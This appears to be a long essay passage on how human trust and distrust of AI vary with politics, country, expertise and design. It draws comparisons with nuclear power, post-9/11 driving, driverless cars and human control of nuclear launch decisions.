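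### What a human's final decision is worth

Organisations that use AI for grave decisions often promise that a human will have the final say, as a safeguard against the AI's mistakes. Suppose the AI and a reviewer working alone would each misjudge 10 cases out of 100. If their mistakes are independent, both should be wrong in only one case out of 100.

That figure depends on the reviewer's judgment staying the same after they see the AI's answer. Suppose instead the reviewer gives way in 60% of disagreements, roughly the rate in the drone experiments. Then 5.4 of the nine errors they would have caught alone get through, plus the one they would have missed anyway. The combined failure rate is 6.4 in 100, more than six times the planned rate. A reviewer this skilled would probably be more confident than the drone participants and give way less often. But even if they gave way in only a quarter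 of disagreements, the failure rate would still be about 3 in 100.

A reviewer can also do harm by overruling an AI that is right. An AI that is right in 90 cases out of 100 gives nine correct answers for every wrong one, so reviewers reduce mistakes only if they reject wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which they reject correct ones. If the AI is right in 99 cases out of 100, the ratio must be above 99. The more accurate the AI, the better a reviewer must be at telling good advice from bad to improve on it. Rejecting everything the AI suggests would only replace its mistakes with the reviewer's.

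Requiring human approval is more useful when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. If wrongly firing a missile does 1,000 times as much harm as wrongly holding fire, a reviewer who blocks 100 justified launches to prevent one unjustified launch is still useful. The drone experiments offer some support for human review, since participants deferred to the robot less readily when it advised treating civilians as enemies, but they still often deferred.

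Real accidents show the same weakness. Horowitz and Kahn describe two from 2003, in which failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. Human errors also contributed, and the established practice was to default to the automated settings. A crew that follows such a practice may have the authority to overrule the system but not be in the habit of doing so.

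Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals. Their own results leave some doubt about the first idea, because their participants had already committed to an answer when the robot spoke, and the film study leaves similar doubt about the second. Holding people responsible for accuracy may help more. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which this reduced dependence on an automated aid, but when they paid their own participants for accuracy, it removed only a small part of the problem.

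Organisations can at least measure how well human oversight works. The nursing researchers writing for AI Frontiers criticise Article 14 of the EU's AI Act and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, for calling for human oversight without examining how AI changes the overseer's decisions. They want organisations to test people and AI together before deployment, with separate results for cases where the AI does well, struggles and fails. They developed a method for doing this, so they have an interest in its adoption, but the drone experiments support their reasoning. If Holbrook and colleagues had tested only unaided accuracy, they would have recorded 72% and missed the fall to 54% with AI advice. A hospital or an army could plant wrong recommendations in realistic exercises and count how many its staff reject.

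## How distrust differs between people, countries and designs

Distrust of an AI system is a useful warning only if it rises with the danger the system poses. One way to test this is to hold the danger constant and vary something else, such as who judges the system, which country they live in or how much control its design gives them. If distrust still changes, that change doesn't reflect a difference in danger.

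### Conservatives and driverless cars

Psychologists have linked political conservatism to stronger reactions to threat and uncertainty, so conservatives might be warier of AI. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) tested this in five studies. In the first, 400 people recruited online rated how comfortable they would be relying on AI to diagnose disease and to control driverless cars. Each standard deviation increase in social conservatism was associated with being 0.13 standard deviations less comfortable with AI diagnosis and 0.19 less with driverless cars, after adjusting for age, gender, income and education.

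These effects are small. Conservatism on its own accounted for about 1% of the variation in comfort with AI diagnosis and 4% with driverless cars. Women were also about ten points less comfortable than men on a 100-point scale.

Perceived risk seems to explain why more conservative people are less comfortable with AI. They thought both uses of AI were riskier, and conservatism no longer predicted comfort once Castelo and Ward controlled for perceived risk. But a general dislike of AI could have produced both the risk ratings and the comfort ratings, as the affect heuristic would predict. Castelo and Ward accept that their data fit other explanations.

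They also tested whether the political gap depends on the stakes. In the second study, 417 people said how much they would trust AI with 27 tasks, from judging jokes to diagnosing disease. Average trust was about the same for consequential and inconsequential tasks. Conservatives trusted AI slightly less than liberals with consequential tasks (an effect of −0.04), while the effect for inconsequential tasks (−0.01) could be chance. The third study randomly assigned 502 people to judge either an AI that drives a car or one that recommends music. More conservative people saw the driving AI as riskier (0.27), but conservatism did not predict how risky the music AI seemed (0.04). So politics seems to affect distrust mainly where mistakes would be serious, although the actual risk of a driverless car doesn't depend on the politics of the person judging it.

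In the last two studies, Castelo and Ward tried to win conservatives over to healthcare AI with arguments based on values such as purity and loyalty, but these worked no better than arguments about fairness. Castelo and Ward also could not rule out that conservatives disliked the companies that make AI, which many saw as liberal. If so, the gap could change with the companies' reputation.

### Party views since 2021

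The political pattern has since changed. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, regularly asks US adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say yes. By June 2025 the two parties were nearly level, at 50% and 51%, because Republican concern had fallen by 9 points in two years while Democratic concern had risen by 5 (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*).

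In 2024 Democrats and Republicans had similar views of AI companies, but two years later almost no Democrats viewed them favourably, according to The Washington Times (2026). The newspaper notes that a new administration that favoured AI and deregulation had taken office in the meantime. The change of government is a more likely cause than a change in the technology, which would probably have moved both parties in the same direction.

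Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats have also become more doubtful than Republicans that the government can regulate AI. They could be reacting to a real danger, since a system is riskier if nobody competent is checking it. But both parties were judging the same government, so at least some of the gap between them must come from something other than the government's competence.

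Pew asked about AI in daily life and compared political parties, while Castelo and Ward asked about particular uses and measured conservatism. Conservatives may therefore still find driverless cars riskier than liberals do, but the political right is no longer more worried about AI in general.

Concern has not closely followed AI's progress either. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It has since stayed between 50% and 52%, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), although AI became far more capable in those years. Aversion in the pooled experiments was weaker from 2020 onwards than before, so two common measures of distrust moved in opposite directions.

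### Experts and the public

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Philipp Brauner and colleagues compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academics who work on AI. Each person read 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years, such as driving cars or running companies. They rated each statement for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) gave the same statements to small samples from Germany and China.

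The table shows the average ratings on a scale from −100 to 100. The weights come from a regression that predicts each person's overall rating from their ratings of risk and benefit. A rating with a weight further from zero has more influence on the prediction.

| Group | People | Risk | Benefit | Overall value | Weight of risk | Weight of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German public | 1,100 | 34.7 | −5.2 | −19.7 | −0.36 | 0.70 |
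| Academic AI experts | 119 | 19.3 | 15.3 | −4.0 | −0.20 | 0.62 |
| Small German sample | 52 | 18.4 | 7.1 | −11.9 | −0.34 | 0.72 |
| Small Chinese sample | 60 | 3.5 | 21.5 | 19.7 | −0.46 | 0.48 |

The public saw more risk in AI than the academics did and gave risk more weight. Risk counted about half as much as benefit for the public and about a third as much for the academics. The public's figure depends on the method, however. When the same team compared the 71 statements instead of the 1,100 people, in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, risk counted about 70% as much as benefit.

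The gap doesn't show which group is right. The academics know more about AI, but their careers depend on it. The researchers contacted about 450 academics, largely through their own networks and public addresses, and those who answered may differ from the rest. One sign that the public's ratings are less precise is that the negative correlation between risk and benefit ratings was much stronger among the public (−0.64) than among the academics (−0.30), so the affect heuristic may influence the public more.

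Despite their different averages, the two groups broadly agreed on which developments were good and which were bad. Their value ratings of the 71 statements correlated at 0.86, so they shared about 73% of the variation between statements. This agreement is the best evidence that public distrust contains some information about particular uses, though both groups could be making the same mistakes.

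The ratings look least reliable for the gravest outcome, human extinction. When the researchers asked people to assume that each development came true, the public rated AI destroying humanity at −43 and AI supervising private life at −51. The academics rated extinction as worse (−81 against −67). It's hard to believe that the public prefers extinction to surveillance. Careless answers would pull an extreme rating towards the middle of the scale, and some people may have found extinction too far-fetched to take seriously. Either way, a regulator who relied on the public's ratings would treat surveillance as the greater danger.

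### Germany, China and other countries

The Chinese participants in the table saw less risk and more benefit in AI than the Germans did. They weighed risk and benefit about equally, while the Germans gave benefit twice the weight of risk. So the Chinese participants' optimism didn't come from caring less about risk.

Brauner and colleagues recruited both groups through personal contacts, so neither represents its country. In the table, the small German sample, with a median age of 25, rated risk 16 points lower on average than the German public did, a slightly larger gap than the 15 points between the German and Chinese samples. Ratings of single statements are even less reliable, because only about a dozen people in each country rated each one. The German sample gave AI knowing personal secrets the lowest possible score, −100, and the Chinese sample gave it +17, but a few different volunteers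 could have changed both figures a lot.

Larger surveys also find differences between countries. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) report in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that Americans were more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries in a 2025 Pew survey. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed existing polls in *What Does the Public Think About AI* and concluded that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. They warn that results depend heavily on question wording, sampling and timing.

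National culture may not explain these differences well. Brauner and colleagues describe a 2025 survey by Wang that covered 20 countries and included standard measures of national culture. Personal characteristics explained most of the variation in views of AI. Men, younger people and people with more education were more positive.

Some of the gap between countries could reflect real differences in danger. For example, an AI that decides who gets a loan is riskier where rejected applicants can't appeal. Brauner and colleagues cite a 17-country survey from 2023 in which trust in AI depended heavily on the institutions that oversee it. Countries may also differ in how much they gain from AI. Where doctors are scarce, a diagnostic program with the same error rate does more good, so people there may sensibly welcome it more without thinking it any safer.

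Neither reason applies well to the largest risks. If an AI system helped someone make a dangerous virus, the virus could spread both to countries that trust AI and to countries that don't. When people in two countries disagree about how dangerous such a system is, at least one group must be wrong.

### A little control over the output

Designers can change how much people distrust an algorithm without changing the algorithm itself. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey looked for a remedy for algorithm aversion, which they had named the year before. They asked 288 people to predict the percentile ranks of 20 American high-school students on a maths test. Participants could base their bonus on their own predictions or on those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

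When participants had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 32% chose it, but 76% chose the same model when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much control they needed:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

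Using the 2-percentile adjustment perfectly would have cut the model's average error only from 17.5 to 15.5, and participants moved the predictions by just 1.3 percentiles on average. In a third experiment, people who could modify the model's predictions were also more likely to believe that the model was better than they were, so a small amount of control changed their opinion of the model as well as their choice.

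Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found a similar effect when 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals. The model was wrong by about 80 bicycles on average. Among people who had to accept its predictions unchanged, 51% chose it, compared with 74% of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 50, a large range given its average error. Half of the participants also saw graphs of how the model used the weather and the time of day. Of these, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The graphs gave people some basis for judging the model, but they affected trust less than the chance to adjust its predictions.

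Giving users control over an algorithm does not always clearly reduce their aversion to it. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming algorithm aversion: A comparison between process and outcome control*, only partly confirmed the effect and reported problems reproducing earlier results. Letting users choose the algorithm's training method also reduced aversion, but letting them change its inputs did not.

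*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 89 effects from 32 experiments on such remedies and found that they reduced aversion by 0.23 on average (measured as g, which is close to d). Changing the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best, at 0.55. If half of people initially chose an algorithm, an effect of 0.23 would raise the share to about 60%, and one of 0.55 would raise it to about 73%. The pooled difference in aversion between high and low stakes was only 0.11. The pooled studies used different tasks and measures, and successful remedies may be easier to publish, so the true gap between these effects may be smaller. Still, changing the setting seems to affect distrust several times as much as changing the stakes.

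Capogrosso and colleagues suggest two promising remedies: telling people how many others found an algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms. Neither would make the algorithm more accurate, but other labels may give people real information about it. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025), which reports five experiments with 1,167 people, found that participants used an algorithm more when it was labeled as learning. If the label was true, they had reason to expect the algorithm to improve.

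### When more trust makes things worse

Reducing distrust helped in the experiments on test scores and bicycles because the model predicted better than most participants. People who could adjust the predictions chose the model more often and made smaller errors. Researchers who see distrust as an obstacle have little reason to check whether letting people adjust predictions would also make them more likely to choose a bad model.

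In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 people in Switzerland the same test-score task, but had them choose between a model and another person who was equally accurate. Some participants had to accept the prediction they received, and others could change it. Being able to change it raised the share of choices in favour of the model from 66% to 73%, and raised participants' confidence in the final predictions from 41 to 48 out of 100.

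The ability to intervene made people more confident, but their changes made the predictions less accurate. Participants were less likely to correct large errors than small ones, and when they did correct large errors, they tended to make smaller changes. Nobody told them the true scores during the task. A company that adds a human override to a dangerous system could therefore reassure its customers without making the system safer.

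### How much of the variation could be information

The experiments on control show most clearly that distrust can vary when danger does not. The model was identical in every condition, so none of the 44-point rise in its popularity in the first test-score experiment reflects a difference in danger. Nor does the gap between conservatives and liberals over the same driverless car, apart from any difference in how much each group would be exposed to it. Differences between countries partly reflect differences in danger, because laws and uses vary, but no study here measures how much of the gap those variations explain.

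Differences in distrust between uses of AI are the most likely to reflect real differences in harm. In Castelo and Ward's third study, people rated the risk of an AI that drives a car at 64 out of 100 and the risk of one that recommends music at 21. Their statistics imply that a person one standard deviation more conservative than average rated the car perhaps 7 to 10 points riskier. The gap between the two tasks was several times larger, so people of different politics would mostly agree about which AI was more dangerous. Up to 73% of the variation between Brauner's 71 statements could reflect real differences in harm, if the academics' ratings are a fair guide to what is harmful, which is a generous assumption.

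A defender of public distrust can therefore reply that a noisy signal may still be useful. People keep smoke alarms even though burnt toast sets them off. As an invented example, suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 are dangerous, and the public distrusts 68% of the dangerous systems and 40% of the safe ones. Of the 428 systems that people distrust, 68 (16%) are dangerous, compared with 32 (6%) of the 572 that they trust. Most of the distrusted systems are safe, but a distrusted system is still nearly three times as likely to be dangerous as a trusted one. Distrust would then be a good reason to inspect a system but not to ban it.

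This reply works for errors that differ from person to person. Political leanings, for example, matter less in an average across the whole population, especially if the regulator only needs to rank systems. It works less well for errors that the maker of a system can cause. In the first test-score experiment, a small amount of control cut the share of people who rejected the model from 68% to 24%. Suppose the makers of dangerous systems add such a control and nobody else does:

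| | Dangerous among distrusted systems | Dangerous among trusted systems |
|---|---|---|
| No system has the control | 68 of 428 (16%) | 32 of 572 (6%) |
| Only the dangerous systems have it | 24 of 384 (6%) | 76 of 616 (12%) |

Trust would then be a sign of danger, and a regulator who inspected only distrusted systems would miss three-quarters of the dangerous ones. If every maker added the control, distrust would fall for safe and dangerous systems alike, and the ranking of systems by distrust would probably stay the same. But makers whose systems attract the most distrust have the strongest reason to reduce it.

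A regulator could partly avoid this problem by polling people on short, standardized descriptions, as Brauner's team did, before they see any product. Companies would then find it harder to influence the polls through design. The polls would still miss a dangerous system whose description sounds harmless, such as a research tool for biologists.

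## What public dread did for safety in nuclear power and on the roads

Surveys and experiments show how distrust varies, but not what happens when people or governments act on it. Researchers have tried to measure the consequences for nuclear power, air travel after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and driverless cars. In the first two, dread moved people from a safer option to a deadlier one. Dread also made nuclear plants safer, but that benefit is much harder to measure.

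### How the accidents changed nuclear power

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, President Carter's commission blamed poor operator training, confusing control rooms and an industry-wide belief that plants were already safe enough. Regulators then demanded better training, clearer instruments and emergency plans. The industry also set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that the firms were willing to police one another because they feared that one more accident anywhere would turn the public against them all. Public dread therefore gave each company a reason to care about its competitors' safety, which it would hardly have had if people had blamed only the plant that failed.

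The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 led operators to modify other reactors of the same design and to found a worldwide version of the inspection body in 1989. After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in 2011, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, which a parliamentary inquiry had found too close to the industry. Other countries checked whether their plants could survive floods and long power cuts.

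The accidents also led governments to close plants. Italy shut its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and Germany closed almost half of its plants immediately after Fukushima. In the fiscal year after the accident, Japan's nuclear output fell by 63% and its output from fossil fuels rose by 26%.

It is less clear how much dread slowed reactor construction. American utilities had begun cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, as demand for electricity grew more slowly and building costs rose. After 1979, new safety rules forced companies to redesign half-built plants, which added further delay and expense. No American utility ordered another reactor for about 30 years. Dread was probably one of several causes of the decline.

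### Deaths from the fuels burned instead

Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated how many people would have died if countries had burned fossil fuels instead of using nuclear power. They multiplied the electricity that reactors generated by the difference in deaths between the energy sources. The rates come from an analysis of European power generation and cover accidents and air pollution at every stage from mining to waste:

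| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 28.67 | 7.15 to 114 |
| Natural gas | 2.82 | 0.7 to 11.2 |
| Nuclear | 0.074 | not given |

A large reactor generates about seven terawatt-hours a year, so replacing one with coal would kill about 200 people a year at these rates, and replacing it with gas about 20. Kharecha and Hansen estimated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009, assuming that coal would otherwise have replaced about 95% of it and gas the rest.

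The death rate for coal could be four times higher or lower, so the total could be anywhere from about 460,000 to more than 7 million. The replacement fuel matters even more, because the same rates would give about 180,000 deaths if gas had replaced all the nuclear power. Kharecha and Hansen consider this unlikely, because efficient gas plants became available only in the early 1990s, after companies had built most of the reactors.

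Even 180,000 is about 37 times the 4,900 deaths they calculate for nuclear power. They think 4,900 is too high, because a United Nations committee could conclusively attribute only 43 deaths to radiation from Chernobyl by 2006. But doctors usually can't distinguish cancers caused by radiation from other cancers, so a count of proven deaths will miss some.

The biggest gap in the estimate is the deaths that could result if civilian nuclear power helped nuclear weapons spread. Kharecha and Hansen left these out because nobody can estimate them with any confidence. If civilian reactors had raised the chance of a war that kills 100 million people by two percentage points over those 39 years, the expected deaths would have cancelled the entire benefit. There is no evidence that the increase was that large, but a risk of catastrophe can outweigh a well-measured benefit even when nobody has measured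 the risk.

Sovacool and colleagues also criticised the paper. In their *Response to comment* (2013), Kharecha and Hansen denied assuming that nuclear power is the only major option for replacing fossil fuels. This matters most for their forecast that nuclear power could prevent a further 420,000 to 7 million deaths by 2050. They call these figures upper limits, because wind, solar and other renewables could replace some of the fossil fuels about as safely.

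### Germany's phase-out

The 1.84 million figure is an estimate of the deaths nuclear power prevented, not of the harm done by dread of it. Germany is a more direct test because its government changed its nuclear policy within months of Fukushima. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data on power plants to model how the electricity system would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found coal plants and imported electricity mostly made up for the lost nuclear power.

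Jarvis and colleagues initially put the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths due to air pollution. In a 2020 version of their summary, quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution, they estimated 1,100 excess deaths a year. These figures imply a value of nearly $8 million per death, so the total depends heavily on how one values a life. In the published version (Jarvis et al., 2022), they lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

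Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to consider the phase-out worthwhile. A rough calculation supports this conclusion. By 2011, the world's reactors had run for a combined 14,000 years or so and had two accidents with major releases of radiation, or one per 7,000 years of operation. At that rate, Germany's 17 reactors would have one such accident about every 400 years. A phase-out costing €3 billion a year would break even only if an accident cost about €1.2 trillion, several times the roughly $200 billion that Japan's government expects Fukushima to cost.

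Two accidents are very little evidence for a failure rate, though, and an accident could cost more in a country as densely populated as Germany. If the true rate were five times higher, an accident costing about €240 billion would be enough to justify the phase-out. German voters had also objected to nuclear power long before Fukushima, partly because there was no permanent site for its waste. An earlier government had agreed on a slower phase-out, and Chancellor Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only months before the accident.

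### Driving instead of flying

Americans who drove instead of flying after 11 September 2001 made a similar exchange without any change in the law. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,600 people died on the road as a result, six times the 256 who died aboard the four hijacked planes. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) notes that driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as one non-stop flight.

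His argument has three steps. Airline travel in the last three months of 2001 was 12% to 20% lower than in the same months of 2000. Road travel then grew unusually fast, especially on rural interstates, where people drive long distances:

| Change in miles driven from a year earlier | All roads | Rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
| January–August 2001 (before the attacks) | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| October–December 2001 | 2.8% | 5.2% |
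| January–March 2002 | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| April–September 2002 | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| October 2002–March 2003 | 0.5% | −0.2% |

He compared fatal crashes with the monthly averages for 1996 to 2000, adding nine crashes a month to those averages because 2001 had been slightly above average before the attacks. In the 12 months after the attacks, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that makes 1,595 additional deaths.

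The extra driving probably doesn't explain all of the extra deaths. People drove only about 2% more than the earlier trend implied, while fatal crashes rose by about 4%. Fatal crashes also returned to normal a year after the attacks, although driving was still above that trend, since the 0.5% growth came on top of the previous winter's 3%. Stress may have made people drive worse for a while. Some travellers may also have driven to avoid the new airport security queues rather than out of fear of flying. If the extra miles were as dangerous as average ones, they would account for roughly 750 deaths, still about three times the number of people aboard the planes.

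*An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?* questioned the inference in Gigerenzer's first paper, which covered only three months. The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from totals for a whole population, and nobody knows whether the people who died would otherwise have flown. But *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) found a larger effect after controlling for weather, road conditions and trends over time. It estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001, about three times Gigerenzer's figure for the same months, and up to 2,300 in total.

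Dread doesn't always have this effect. López-Rousseau (2005), in *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*, studied Spain after bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed about 200 people in March 2004. Spaniards avoided trains for about two months, but they did not drive more, and fatal road accidents fell. Gigerenzer suggests the reasons were Spain's weaker car culture, better public transport and long experience of terrorism. The fear was similar in both countries, but it led to more deaths only where people replaced the dreaded journey with a more dangerous one.

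### Driverless cars

People dread the new technology of driverless cars but are used to the dangers of human driving. Waymo, the largest American operator, publishes its crash record and compares its 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, with police records of human crashes in the same cities. By its own analysis, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. They had about 3 serious or fatal crashes, 95% fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers.

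Waymo raised the crash figure for human drivers because people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo also gave more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It does not yet report deaths separately. Americans average little more than one road death per 100 million miles, so its cars have not driven far enough for a reliable comparison.

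An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, reached a similar result by a different method. Researchers read the reports of driverless crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found 68% fewer such crashes per mile than among human drivers. The result rests on only 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles, and it varied widely by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. But IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reported 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's analysis.

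In November 2026 California nevertheless banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. According to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three of them had entered an active construction closure on 5 November. The next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and a video spread widely. Similar incidents had occurred in May. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard" because workers and equipment were present in the construction zones. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, but it also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

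The safety record and the ban are compatible. Both Waymo and the IIHS researchers excluded freeways from their comparisons, and a car that drives into a work zone without hitting anyone doesn't appear in crash statistics. Three cars entering the same closure also suggests a fault in their shared software, which could put many cars in the same danger at once. The ban is closer to a demand for evidence than a refusal, since the cars still drive on city streets and Waymo can end it by showing that it has fixed the problem.

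The state's published reasons don't include a comparison with human drivers, though, who also crash in work zones, where about 900 people die each year in the United States. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the ban makes freeways safer. The effect on safety of avoiding Waymo is easier to estimate on city streets. At the company's rates, every million miles that go back to human drivers add about three injury crashes.

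Earlier reactions were more sweeping. Teoh and colleagues write that two notorious crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a car operated by Cruise dragged a woman whom a human driver had knocked into its path. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that driverless cars could save tens of thousands of lives a year, but that adoption is slower because people believe they drive better than average. That forecast assumes that the results from Waymo's cities would hold on other roads, and analysts have pointed out that its cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

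The Cruise case also shows that people can have good reasons for distrust that a crash rate doesn't capture. California said it suspended the company's permits partly because Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology. A regulator also can't rely on a company's crash rate if it can't trust the company's reports.

### Should regulators follow public fear?

Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public fear makes governments spend heavily on small risks and neglect larger ones. One of his examples is a toxic waste site in a New Hampshire swamp where no children played. A company went to court over a final $9.3 million of cleanup, which would have let children safely eat small amounts of the soil on 245 days a year instead of 70. Breyer wanted a small group of experienced officials, with some protection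 from politics, to compare risks across agencies and move money to where it would save more lives.

Cass Sunstein, who named probability neglect, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a rule of always taking precautions gives no guidance, because precautions carry risks of their own. Closing a reactor, for example, prevents a possible accident but adds smoke if coal replaces its power. He recommended that governments weigh the costs and benefits of both options, and accepted that fear is itself a harm they may try to reduce. He made an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, where he thought it could make sense to guard against the worst outcome.

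Paul Slovic's research found that lay people mean more by "risk" than the number of deaths, so he disagrees that the public is simply making mistakes. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), he, the legal scholar Dan Kahan and two colleagues criticised Sunstein and argued that people judge risks partly according to their vision of a good society, a tendency they called cultural cognition. Someone who values equality and distrusts industry will tend to see nuclear power as more dangerous than someone who admires private enterprise. If so, letting experts decide settles a political disagreement without a vote.

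Sunstein replied that values can't make a false belief about danger true. This is a strong answer to part of the argument, because if people's values shape their beliefs about the chance of an accident, those beliefs are less reliable evidence of that chance. Governments should respect a voter's wish not to have risks imposed on her, but coal smoke is also an imposed risk, and few Germans who opposed nuclear power would have said they preferred 1,100 deaths a year from polluted air. Breyer and Sunstein have the better case on what should replace the reactors.

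Slovic and Kahan have the better case on trust. Japan's regulator was too close to the industry, and Cruise's reports were unreliable. People who distrusted these institutions before the accidents were right about a problem that past death counts could not have revealed. Fukushima's harm also went well beyond radiation deaths. More than 150,000 people had to leave their homes, and a death count would miss most of that loss.

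Public dread is therefore a better guide to which institutions need scrutiny than to which technology to abandon. In the nuclear industry it led to inspections, training and a more independent regulator in Japan. It did the most measurable damage when governments or travellers rejected one option without checking how dangerous the alternative was.

### Which lessons carry over to advanced AI

The strongest evidence against dread comes from risks that researchers can measure. American roads have about 3,000 fatal crashes a month, so a few months of data were enough to reveal a 4% increase. Waymo's cars produce comparable records every day. Estimates for nuclear power are much rougher, because coal's harm is uncertain by a factor of four and there have been only two major releases of radiation to judge accidents by. No comparable record exists for AI disasters that could kill thousands or millions,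 so people who call fear of them excessive can't support the claim with a count, as Gigerenzer could. But hospitals can collect the numbers for everyday AI, such as software that reads scans.

The harm done by caution also depends on what people would use instead. Dread led to deaths in Germany and on American roads because people turned to coal and cars, which kill so many. Refusing a good diagnostic AI could also lead to deaths, since doctors miss tumours too. Keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons probably does much less harm, because the existing procedures, which rely on people, have produced dangerous false alarms but no mistaken launch. Research tools for biology fall between these cases. Refusing a tool might delay a vaccine and accepting it might help someone make a virus, but nobody has good estimates of either risk.

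Finally, some mistakes are easier to undo than others. California can lift its freeway ban as soon as Waymo fixes the fault, so an unnecessary ban would do limited harm. Germany can't easily reopen reactors that it has begun to dismantle. A company can withdraw a faulty AI model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

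## Whether distrust slows advanced AI where failure could be catastrophic

Distrust slows a dangerous use of AI only if it affects the decisions of someone who can refuse, delay or forbid that use. For nuclear weapons, those people are heads of state, commanders and officers on duty. For new AI models, they are company executives and any regulators with the legal power to intervene. Voters can't stop a model's training directly, so their distrust matters only if it influences those executives or regulators. No study appears to measure how much public distrust has delayed any AI system where failure could be catastrophic. The evidence consists of written policies, survey experiments and recent decisions by governments and companies, and the causes of those decisions are often unclear.

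### Nuclear command

An operator's distrust of a machine may once have prevented a nuclear war. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The system had in fact detected sunlight on clouds. Petrov later explained that he hadn't fully trusted the new system and that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles.

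Such doubt is usually justified, because false alarms are much more common than attacks. Suppose, hypothetically, that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 in any year, and that the warning system catches every attack but also raises a false alarm every five years on average. Only about one alarm in 200 would be real. Petrov also had his own reason to think the alarm was wrong, whereas participants in the drone experiments had no way to check the robot's advice.

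Governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over that decision. The US defence authorisation law for 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

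These commitments are weaker than they may seem. The statement by Biden and Xi is not a treaty, and neither country can check whether the other follows it. The American law states a policy but doesn't specify how much time or information the human must have. The 2022 promise was the broadest, because it covered the information that reaches the president as well as the launch. A US-led declaration on military AI included a similar promise in February 2023, but the final version that November left it out.

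The gap matters because a president might have ten minutes or less to respond to a reported attack. An AI could judge whether the attack is real and draw up the options, and a human would still make the decision. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, who then led American nuclear forces, argued that AI would improve decisions but must never make them. If leaders defer to AI advice as often as people did in the drone experiments, the human decision would add little protection.

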